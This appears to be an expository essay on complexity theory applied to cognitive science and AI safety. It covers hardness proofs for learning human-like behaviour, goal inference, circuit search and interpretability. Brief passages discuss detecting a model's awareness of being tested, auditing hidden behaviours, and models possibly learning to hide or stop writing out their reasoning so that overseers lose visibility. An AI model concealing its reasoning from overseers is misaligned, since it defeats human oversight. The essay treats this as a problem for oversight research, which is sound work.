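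| What the searcher relies on | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | P²·2ᴾ·2ᴹ | About 10³⁰⁰⁵ years |
| Objects occupy compact regions | P^3.5·2ᴹ | 3.2 years |
| Also, only two features matter for this task | P^3.5·2² | 4.6 days |
| Also, a coarse copy with 100 locations is enough | The same, with P = 100 | 0.04 seconds |

Searching only compact regions gives the first reduction in computation. A region can be centred in P places and have about √P sizes, which gives about P^1.5 regions, or a million in this image. Knowledge of the task reduces the work further, so someone looking for a red mug can ignore motion and texture. Attending to one part of the image can reduce it again. In this example, most of the reduction comes from a fact about the world, that objects usually hold together, but the search is still far too slow without knowledge of the task.

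Each shortcut makes the searcher worse at something. A searcher that checks only compact regions may miss a constellation or a flock of birds, and one that uses a coarse copy of the image may miss a small mug. When a quick method fails, the searcher has to try slower ones. Tsotsos thinks people do this, and cites experiments in which they took longer to find a target that resembled the things around it.

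### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) used an intractability argument against engineers who hope to build human-like or human-level AI by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data about human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

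- A distribution D of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation described in n bits and b is something a person might do in it. Ingenia can draw as many samples as time allows.
- The set B of all possible behaviours, and for each situation the set Bₛ of behaviours that would be human-like.
- A limit K on the length of the program that Ingenia produces.

Ingenia must find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

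Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D.

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The functions δ and ε only have to be non-negligible, meaning that for some fixed d they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large. Suppose n is 100 and ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in any given situation, so random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With ε(n) = 1/n², Ingenia's algorithm needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time, and with δ(n) = 1/n², Ingenia needs to find such an algorithm in only one attempt out of 10,000.

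Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable. Their proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, where the solver receives random samples of inputs with yes/no answers and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size at most k predicts every answer, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a minute amount. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to tell which. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would make it easy:

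1. Run the learning method several times on the samples, with K = k.
2. Test each program it produces on fresh samples and keep the best one.
3. If that program does noticeably better than a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the "chance" case no program of the permitted size could pass the test, and in the "perfect" case a working method would almost certainly find one that does. The result holds even if every candidate program runs quickly, because the difficulty is in finding one that passes. It therefore doesn't depend on human thinking being intractable.

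The paper concludes that it is astronomically unlikely that anyone will build a human-like mind in the next few decades, and that it is false to call such AI inevitable. It describes existing systems as "decoys" that fail even the theorem's low standard and are wrong in exponentially many situations. It argues that building the mind one capacity at a time would not help, because a fast way to build the parts and combine them would also be a fast way to build the whole.

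### Guerzhoy's objection

The learning method in this proof has to work on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof goes wrong here because the meaning of D changes. D describes human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time.

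The reduction fails if D describes human behaviour, because a method that learns well from human data might do badly on Perfect-vs-Chance. If D is arbitrary, the reduction works, but the theorem then shows only that no fast method can learn every function that a fast program can compute. Theorists have known since the 1980s that this is true under standard assumptions.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human-like AI" with "classifying the photographs in ImageNet", a collection of labelled pictures. Nothing in the proof refers to minds, so the same reasoning would imply that this task is intractable too. Yet neural networks have classified ImageNet photographs well since 2012.

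Guerzhoy also gives the example of learning from examples whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy for images of any size, but the substitution would "prove" it intractable too. The example answers the possible objection that ImageNet is one collection of limited size, while the theorem is about how difficulty grows.

The mistake resembles saying that a particular logical formula is hard because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might be easy because each clause has only two variables. Van Rooij and colleagues present their theorem as a lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Ingenia perfect data and other advantages that engineers lack. But as Guerzhoy points out, they also made Ingenia's task harder in one respect by requiring a method that works for any distribution, so the result is not a lower bound. The limit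 on program length may also add to the difficulty. The theorem does not rule out quickly finding a program somewhat longer than K that does just as well.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes much further and claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human abilities, because its results are mostly about fully general solutions. But some limits on learning are practical. If a cipher is secure, no AI system can learn to read its messages from examples. Guerzhoy objects only that nobody has shown that human behaviour is like a cipher.

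### Why the learner's assumptions matter

Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, contains almost no illegal ones. A learner can benefit from such structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well.

Convolutional networks show how much a correct assumption about the data can help. They apply the same small pattern detector everywhere in an image, on the assumption that an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it is. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a detector that covers the whole image has 10,000 weights to learn, while a five-by-five detector reused everywhere has 25. If someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the assumption would be false and the advantage would disappear, even though the pictures would contain the same information.

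Without any bias, learning is impossible. If every way of labelling the possible inputs is equally likely, the examples seen so far give no information about the label of a new input. Theorists call results of this kind No Free Lunch theorems. A learner with the right bias for a particular task can still learn it, so these theorems don't show that learning fails on that task. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right bias for human-level AI, but says no one has proved this.

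Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. One way is to describe human behaviour mathematically and reduce a hard problem to learning that behaviour, but nobody has such a description. Another is to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and the results of some algorithms are very hard to predict from examples. For example, a clerk might encipher messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random digits used only once. No AI system could learn to predict the enciphered messages without the pad, but neither could another person, so this failure would not show that the system was below human level. If the data also included the clerk's working, or a program for the procedure, learning could become much easier.

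*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, so if producing them were intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This leaves out a third possibility, that the task is intractable in general but feasible in the one case that evolution faced. The theorems of Rich and colleagues about evolution also left that possibility open.

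### The replies, and AI in late 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated that readers would point to impressive AI systems. They answer that these systems look human-like only in undemanding tests, and that anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. This could be true, but experiments would have to establish it, and the theorem adds nothing to the experimental results unless it applies to human data. Guerzhoy also reports that van Rooij considers it important that the proof covers only distributions a program can sample in polynomial time. That restriction still allows functions based on cryptography, and nobody has shown that such functions arise naturally in human behaviour.

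*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) restates the theorem's conclusion and adds that the Sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. It also points out that theorists who analyse existing models of cognition find that the tractable ones handle only a narrow range of inputs and the general ones are intractable. This is evidence that nobody has yet written down a tractable general theory of the mind. It is weaker evidence about what training can achieve, because training can produce a working system that nobody can describe in such a theory. The article does not address Guerzhoy's objection, and van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct answer to it.

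The claim that AI systems fail even the theorem's low standard is hard to reconcile with what they do in late 2026. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of 20 characters, each a letter or a space. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ such replies. Even if a trillion of them suit a given question, a random reply is suitable only about once in 4 × 10¹⁶ tries. Language models do far better than that on ordinary questions. The standard concerns growth in n, so no finite test can settle whether a method meets it. But if the theorem showed that learning from human data fails so low a standard, some sign of that failure should have appeared by now.

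AI systems have also done things that few people could do, such as proving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, but that doesn't make them human-like. Under the theorem's formula, even a brilliant answer is a failure if no person would have given it, and a Go program would fail by playing better than any human. So even if the theorem did apply to human data, it would limit how well a system can imitate people, not how capable or dangerous it could become by other means.

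### When nobody knows whether the task can be done

Tsotsos and Guerzhoy both argue from systems that already do the task. Tsotsos argues that because our brains cope so well with the problems they face, formal definitions that make those problems intractable must be wrong. Guerzhoy similarly argues that because image classifiers work on ImageNet, the problem they solve isn't the intractable one in the proof.

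Alignment researchers have no such example for full oversight, meaning a method that would reveal every dangerous thing that any capable AI system might do. The two inferences therefore come out differently:

| | Cognitive science | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People have the capacity φ | Developers want to achieve the goal G |
| Hardness result | Computing f is intractable | Solving g, a formal version of G, is intractable |
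| Conclusion | φ is not f | Either G is out of reach, or achieving G doesn't require solving g |

A hardness proof doesn't show which of the two possibilities in the last cell is true. Anyone who concludes that safe AI is impossible is assuming that g captures the goal, and anyone who concludes that the problem just needs restating is assuming that the goal is achievable.

The dispute about AI-by-Learning shows how easy it is to slip from one kind of argument to the other. Human minds exist, so a human-level system is possible. That doesn't show that engineers can find one by training on data, so van Rooij and colleagues could reasonably ask whether the search is feasible. But after proving their theorem, they concluded that the goal was out of reach without ruling out that they had stated the goal too strongly.

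Alignment researchers do have some partial examples, such as the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified. Each shows that a restricted version of the goal is achievable, but not how far engineers can relax the restriction. People also supervise other people without reading their brains, and audits and courts catch a good deal of wrongdoing. Such oversight is useful, but it offers no guarantees, and it developed for overseeing agents with roughly human abilities.

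A second difference between the fields is that a psychologist who replaces an intractable function with a tractable one still has to match what people do. If Thagard's theory became tractable by predicting that jurors accept everything they hear, experiments would soon refute it. An AI developer who replaces "no input triggers this behaviour" with "none of our 500 test prompts triggers it" faces no such check. The new question is easy, but even a reassuring answer would be worth little against a determined attacker.

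The best available way to check whether the problem must be solved is to look at the decision that depends on the answer, such as whether to release a model or which part of it to repair. If an easier question would support the same decision, the original goal was too strong. The pessimistic reading of the hardness result becomes more plausible if every question that could support the decision turns out to be hard.

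### Three safety questions and their formal versions

The table below applies this to three questions people ask about AI systems. Each can mean more than one thing, depending on why they ask.

| Question | What the answer is for | Formal query | An easier substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this answer? | Challenging one decision | Smallest sufficient reason | A sufficient reason that may include unnecessary facts |
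| | Removing the cause | Smallest necessary circuit | Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit |
| Does it contain a given concept? | Monitoring the model | Any set of units that reveals the concept on new inputs | Single units that separate two lists of examples |
| Can any input trigger a given behaviour? | Deciding whether to release it | Verification over all permitted inputs | Tests on a sample, or verification near particular inputs |

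Suppose a hospital's model advises sending a patient home, and a doctor wants to know why in order to check the advice. A list of facts that settled it may be enough, even if the list is longer than necessary. If four facts would do, a list of six wastes a minute of the doctor's time, but a list of 600 is almost useless because the doctor can't tell which facts matter. How much is lost by using the easier query therefore depends on how many unnecessary facts it allows, and its definition sets no limit on that.

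The doctor might instead want to know what would have changed the advice. The formal query is then to find the smallest change to the input that changes the output, and a sufficient reason is a poor substitute for that change. The patient's normal temperature and blood pressure might together be enough to determine the advice, but the doctor still would not know how high a temperature would have reversed it.

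An engineer who wants to remove the cause has a different problem, because deleting a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit may leave another circuit that gives the same bad advice. The engineer can check for this with little computation by running the altered network on the same patient, then search again and delete more if needed. This may well fix the advice for patients on file without finding the smallest necessary circuit. However, the method is imprecise, since each deletion may damage something else, and it gives no assurance about patients who are not on file.

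Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents a given concept, such as the fact that it is being tested. They collect transcripts of tests and of ordinary use, then look for single units that are active on one collection and inactive on the other. This search is quick, but a unit it finds may respond to something else. For example, if the tests happen to be longer than the ordinary conversations, the search will also find units that respond to length.

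A search for single units can also miss a concept that is present. For example, two units might always match in ordinary use, both on or both off, and always differ in tests. If the two patterns in each setting are equally common, each unit is on half the time in both settings. Neither unit alone can then distinguish tests from ordinary use, though the two together do so perfectly. Researchers could also test every pair, since a network of 10,000 units has only about 50 million pairs, but it has about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten.

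At the other extreme, a query can be so broad that the answer is always yes. If a network's first layer preserves its whole input, a program could compute from that layer anything computable from the input, including things the network never computes. "Contains the concept" then means only that the information was in the input. To make the query useful, researchers must limit the computation they do on the network's activity, for example by allowing only a weighted sum of the units. That limit is a choice about what counts as containing a concept, and a hardness result for one choice needn't carry over to another.

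To test whether the network also *uses* the concept, researchers can change the relevant units and see whether the behaviour changes. A team that only needs a warning signal can skip this test, as long as the signal stays accurate on new transcripts. A team that wants to claim the model lacks the concept needs much more evidence, because it has to rule out every encoding the network could use.

Developers usually test a sample of inputs instead of verifying that no input can trigger a given behaviour. If a million random tests find no failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, for inputs that arise in the same way as the tests. That still allows about 3,000 failures over a billion uses, which might be acceptable for a model that suggests recipes but not for one that controls a weapon or that attackers can probe.

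Verification near particular inputs does not cover inputs outside those regions. It suits a classifier whose main danger is slight interference with a camera image better than it suits a chatbot, because a request for the same dangerous information can be worded in countless ways that are far apart as strings of characters.

A developer can also have a judge program check each output, as Melo and colleagues suggest, instead of searching for troublesome inputs in advance. For a chatbot, a good enough judge may support the same decision to release. But the developer learns nothing in advance about how often the judge will have to intervene. If the judge misses a dangerous action that nobody can undo, finding the input that triggered it afterwards won't prevent the harm.

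All these versions need a definition of the behaviour. "The label stays the same" is easy to write as a constraint on a network's outputs, whereas "the reply would help someone make a pathogen" is not.

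## Which quantities may be assumed small

A team that has to solve a problem proved hard may still meet only instances in which some quantity k is small. The problem may be fixed-parameter tractable in k, as Vertex Cover is in the size of the cover. This would not contradict the hardness proof, because an NP-hardness proof relies on instances in which k can grow with the input, and a team whose k never exceeds 10 will not meet most of them.

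The team needs evidence that k is small in the cases it will meet, not just a wish for the problem to be tractable. And k must stay small as the cases get larger. If k is always 1% of a network's units, it grows from 10 in a network of 1,000 units to 100 in a network of 10,000, and 2ᵏ rises from about 1,000 to about 10³⁰.

How small k must be depends on f(k), the exponential part of the running time. At a billion steps a second, 2ᵏ steps take about a second when k is 30. If f(k) is 2^(2ᵏ), the steps take about four seconds when k is 5 and almost 600 years when k is 6.

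### How people infer goals so quickly

People who watch someone act can often tell at once what the person is trying to do. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a theory of this ability called Bayesian inverse planning. The observer assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals well, and works backwards to the combination of goals that maximises

Pr(goals | observed actions and states of the world).

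*Intentional communication* gives the example of someone who stops to scratch their chin while tying their shoelaces. The pause is inefficient if the only goal is to tie the laces, so an observer will probably infer a second goal, relieving an itch.

Finding the best combination of goals is NP-hard in general. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, asked which features of a situation make it hard. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, list the five quantities that they tested:

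- the number of actions the observer sees
- the number of options for each action
- the number of goals the observer has to infer
- the number of options for each goal
- the doubt that remains, 1 − p, where p is the probability of the best explanation.

| Quantities kept small together | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Actions seen, options per action, number of goals | No |
| Actions seen, options per action, options per goal | No |
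| Number of goals, options per goal | Yes |
| Doubt, options per goal | Yes |

The number of goals and the number of options per goal must both be small, as a search that tries every combination shows. Three goals with four options each have only 64 combinations. Twenty goals with four options each have about a trillion, and so do three goals with 10,000 options each. The result about doubt has a different explanation. Roughly, if the best combination has a probability of 0.95, the other combinations share the remaining 0.05, so a search can abandon most wrong guesses early.

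The theory therefore predicts that people will infer goals quickly when each goal has few options and either there are few goals or the behaviour leaves little doubt. They should slow down or make mistakes when someone ambiguously pursues many goals at once, and showing them a shorter sequence of actions should not be enough to restore their speed. *Intentional communication* recommends testing this in the laboratory by varying the situation and comparing people's behaviour and brain activity with the demands the model predicts. Zeppi and Blokpoel add that someone who wants to be understood quickly might pursue only a few goals at a time.

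An earlier analysis, from 2010, had found that a small number of goals, or a highly probable best explanation, was enough for tractability. It treated each goal as either present or absent, an unstated assumption that fixed the number of options per goal at two. The later analysis made that number a parameter, which then appeared in every known tractability result.

### Reasons for a parameter to be small

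Zeppi and Blokpoel looked for independent reasons why these quantities would be small. They started from the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's mindshaping hypothesis, which holds that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and so easier to interpret. Norms and teaching could reduce doubt about what an action means. Habits and rituals could limit how many goals people pursue at once.

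They found no such mechanism for limiting the options per goal. Even if two people have all the same possible intentions, there may still be an enormous number of them. An observer might first select the few relevant options, but deciding what is relevant is itself a notoriously hard problem. The explanation therefore doesn't fully justify assuming that there are few options per goal, which every tractability result requires.

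*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) offers a possible mechanism. In its experiment, participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word the person was spelling. The paper's model uses cues in the scene to propose a few candidate words and evaluates only those. It was about as accurate at guessing the word as a model that evaluated hundreds of words exactly, used a fraction of the computation, and better predicted people's guesses. It also accounts for the mistakes people make when the early letters are misleading. These mistakes are evidence that people consider only a short list, since an observer who weighed every word would not make them in the same way.

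A critic can object that a theorist could rescue almost any theory by choosing parameters after the fact. Five quantities give 31 combinations to try. If assuming that the quantities in one combination are small makes the problem tractable, the theorist can cite people's speed as proof that they are small. The argument is then circular, because it also uses the small quantities to explain the speed.

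Measuring the quantity separately avoids this circularity. Experimenters could give observers many plausible options for each goal, under conditions where the theory predicts slow inference. If people remained fast, that would be evidence against the theory. Proofs can also rule out a suspected source of intractability. Many researchers thought that reasoning about other minds is hard because of nested thoughts such as "you believe that I believe that you believe". *Parameterized complexity of theory of mind reasoning in dynamic epistemic logic* models such reasoning and proves it PSPACE-complete, but also proves that the depth of nesting is not a source of the intractability.

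Measuring these quantities matters even more for neural networks. People infer goals quickly, which shows that something makes that task easier, but a developer working with a neural network may not know whether their task can be done at all.

### What small quantities do for circuit searches

Some quantities in neural networks are small for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Depth is the clearest example, since designers choose it and anyone can count the layers. But Adolfi and colleagues found that bounding depth does not make most circuit searches tractable, even when several other quantities are also bounded. The table adds to the earlier result about sufficient circuits. Except in the last two rows, each result holds both for given inputs and for all inputs.

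| Task | Quantities kept small together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Depth, inputs, outputs, largest weight, largest bias, units removed | W[1]-hard |
| Patching | Depth, outputs, largest weight, largest bias, units patched | W[2]-hard |
| Necessary circuit | Depth, inputs, outputs, largest weight, circuit size | W[1]-hard |
| Robustness | Depth, inputs, outputs, largest weight, largest bias, units removed | coW[1]-hard |
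| Robustness, given inputs | Units in the tested set H | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Robustness, all inputs | Units in the tested set H, inputs | Fixed-parameter tractable |

Theorists believe W[2]-hard problems are at least as intractable as W[1]-hard ones. The class coW[1] is W[1] with "yes" and "no" exchanged. None of the lists includes network width, so a small circuit can still be hidden among an enormous number of units in a shallow network.

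The robustness question becomes easier because it concerns only a chosen set H of units. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model would still refuse a particular request after losing some of 20 units that seem to support the refusal. The auditor can switch off each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets in turn, which takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 runs a second. A larger network makes each run slower but does not add subsets. With 100 units in H, there are about 10³⁰ subsets, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. But if the auditor cares only about losing up to three of the 100 units, there are 166,751 cases, which take less than three minutes.

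Checking that the behaviour persists on *every* input also requires a small number of input units. With 20 units in H and ten yes/no inputs, testing every combination takes about a billion runs, or 12 days. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this. GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Whether a small H alone is enough for the global question is still open.

In this case the auditor chooses H, and so does not have to assume that the parameter is small. The answer is narrower, however, because the test will not detect a unit outside H that also supports the refusal. Finding the right 20 units among thousands may also be as hard as the searches in the upper rows of the table.

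### Networks trained to have few connections

Adolfi and colleagues doubted that trained networks have helpful structure, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to create it on purpose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

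They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when the activity of every other component was replaced with its average value. Among models with the same overall prediction error, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models. Removing a circuit's components from the full sparse network also made it much worse at the task, which suggests that the program had found the components the network uses for that task.

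The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head carries that record to the end of the string. A second circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct for both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability, so in this case the explanation held beyond the examples used to find it.

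Sparsity made the models less capable for their size. Making them larger improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day, even though the team had chosen tasks that looked simple.

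Even a small circuit can be hard to find, since a network of 10,000 units has about 2 × 10³⁹ possible sets of 12 units. The OpenAI team avoided searching through such sets by using gradient descent to decide which components to keep, but this method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

The number of connections each unit receives may matter more. Adolfi and colleagues do not list it among their parameters, and in the network they build from Clique, the output unit receives a connection from every friendship unit. A unit with no path to the output can't affect it, so a researcher can start at the output and work backwards. If no unit receives more than three connections, there are at most about 50 million circuits of 12 units to check, however large the network is. With ten connections per unit, the number rises to about 100 trillion. So for a given input, finding a small sufficient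 circuit in a perceptron network is fixed-parameter tractable if circuit size and the number of connections each unit receives are both small.

This argument does not apply directly to OpenAI's models, because their training limits the average number of connections but not the maximum, and attention lets a component read from every earlier token. The models still come fairly close to the favourable case. In the circuit for quotation marks, the four central components have about ten connections each to the rest of the network, 41 in total, and the circuit uses nine of the 41.

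### How many jobs a neuron has

Other researchers argue that ordinary networks are already much tidier than most people thought. The dispute is about neurons, the units in a transformer's perceptron blocks, many of which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "neuron poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated jobs turn out to share a history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually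 "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak responses are included and on what counts as one job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can respond to unrelated subjects but make the same contribution each time. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both to an answer about who wrote a Gospel and to an answer about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Changing a fact that a model states usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact.

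Neither study measured a parameter in the hardness theorems. In the network built from Clique, each unit represents either one person or one friendship. Anyone could label all of its units, but finding the smallest sufficient circuit, meaning the smallest group of units that is enough to produce a behaviour, is still W[1]-hard.

Chris Potts of Stanford University makes the broader criticism that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

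Single-purpose neurons would still help with easier questions, such as which individual neurons separate two sets of prompts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

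### A parameter that grows with the model

The number of neurons that a model needs for each prediction is closer to a quantity in the theorems, since it resembles the size of a circuit. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measured this number in a model that sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 8%, raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%.

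In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) then asked how many neurons each of 23 open models needs if its error may rise by no more than that amount. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
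|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If this number is the parameter k, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ steps is useless even for the smallest of these models, and k grows with model size. But the test measures circuit size only indirectly. It selects neurons by how active they are, so a better selection might need fewer. It also preserves the model's predictions in general, and a circuit for one narrow behaviour could be much smaller. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce had already shown that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. The measurements still show why a small percentage is not enough to make a problem tractable.

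### Finding structure or training for it

Using structure that a model already has does not reduce its capability, but someone has to look for that structure again in each new model. The evidence so far comes from models whose weights are public. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

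Structure that developers impose is easier to confirm. Anyone with the weights can count how many are zero, but two people may disagree about whether a neuron has one function or two. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have understandable roles, far more than in dense models. This suggests that some useful structure appears only when developers train for it.

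Gao and colleagues have also tried to get some of the benefit without replacing the dense model. They train a sparse model alongside it, with links that translate between the two at every layer, so that researchers can study the sparse one instead. Their results are preliminary, and the method raises the new question of whether the sparse model matches the dense one on the inputs that matter.

Helpful structure can also arise by accident. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, with architectural improvements but the same network size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99–100% were in the new version. Engineers had introduced the improvements to help deep layers learn, not to make neurons interpretable, so later improvements may not have the same effect.

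### Losing a helpful structure

Readable reasoning makes oversight easier, but it may not last. Many language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary text before they answer. If a model solves a problem in 50 written steps and a human overseer can check each one, the overseer has 50 small tasks and may never need to search the network for a circuit. The simplest doubly-efficient debate protocol benefits in the same way from an argument written out in full.

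One could treat the amount of computation between written steps as a parameter. It stays small only while models need to write down their intermediate steps or their developers train them to. If a model can do the same work without writing, the overseer sees only the question and the answer, and has to go back to studying the network's internal activity.

Future models might also learn to control what their written reasoning reveals. Written steps help the overseer only if they reflect the computation that produced the answer, so the overseer could lose this help even if the models kept writing them.

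Developers can test how much a new model still depends on written steps by giving it hard problems and making it answer without writing anything first. They could also try to train models to keep reasoning in readable text, much as the OpenAI team forced weights to be zero. This could also have a drawback, since a model that writes out every step takes longer to answer.

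## Whether approximation and heuristics escape the hardness

The usual advice for an NP-hard problem is to settle for approximate answers instead of exact ones. Computer scientists give this advice to programmers, and many cognitive scientists have followed it. The philosopher Elijah Millgram called looking for approximate solutions "the sensible approach". Interpretability researchers mostly settle for approximations too, since the widely used circuit-finding programs aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

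Approximation and heuristics often work when solving a problem exactly is intractable, but many hardness proofs rule out approximate methods too. Which methods a proof rules out depends on whether "approximate" means wrong on only a few inputs, close to the right answer, or nearly as good as the right answer.

### A heuristic computes a different function

A heuristic is a fast procedure known to give the wrong output on some inputs, so van Rooij and colleagues don't accept heuristics as explanations of how people compute intractable functions.

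The juror from Thagard's coherence theory shows how a heuristic can miss the best answer. Suppose the juror considers propositions in the order they come to mind, and accepts or rejects each one so as to satisfy the greater weight of constraints with those already settled. The juror starts by accepting that the defendant's fingerprints are on the safe. If the next thought is that someone else opened the safe, the juror accepts that too, because it explains the fingerprints a little. The juror then considers whether the defendant opened it. Accepting this would satisfy a constraint of weight 2 and rejecting it one of weight 3, so the juror rejects it. The result scores 4, but the most coherent view, in which the defendant opened the safe, scores 5.

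A psychologist who says both that jurors maximise coherence and that they use this procedure makes incompatible predictions about what this juror will believe. The psychologist could drop the first claim and say that jurors compute whatever the procedure computes. That theory is consistent and makes the new prediction that verdicts depend on the order in which ideas come up, but it is no longer the theory that people maximise coherence. Van Rooij and colleagues leave readers to decide whether such a change refines the original description or abandons it.

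Defenders of heuristics usually reply that heuristics' errors are too rare or too small to matter. Van Rooij and colleagues answer with three lemmas that all assume P ≠ NP.

### How rare the errors can be

If P ≠ NP, a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard function must give wrong outputs on infinitely many inputs. Suppose a heuristic were wrong on only a million inputs. A program could store the right answers to those inputs in a table and check the table before running the heuristic. The table has a fixed size, so checking it adds only a fixed amount of time. The program would therefore compute the function correctly in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

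This leaves open the possibility that errors are rare but never stop turning up as inputs get longer. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) collects stronger results, about heuristics with a bounded number of errors among inputs of each length n. The table shows what would follow if a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem met such a bound.

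| Errors among inputs of length n | Consequence |
|---|---|
| At most a polynomial, such as n³ | P = NP |
| At most quasi-polynomial, such as n^(log n) | Every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, and EXP = NEXP |
| At most 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0, once n is large | The polynomial hierarchy has only finitely many distinct levels |
| About 2^(n^(1/k)) for one fixed k | Nothing surprising, since some NP-complete problems have such heuristics |

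Theorists think the consequences in the first three rows are very unlikely. People who work with heuristics don't always realise how strong a claim with such consequences is. At a thesis defence that Hemaspaandra or Williams attended, the candidate guessed that his heuristic made at most quasi-polynomially many errors. If he were right, all of NP would have unexpectedly fast algorithms.

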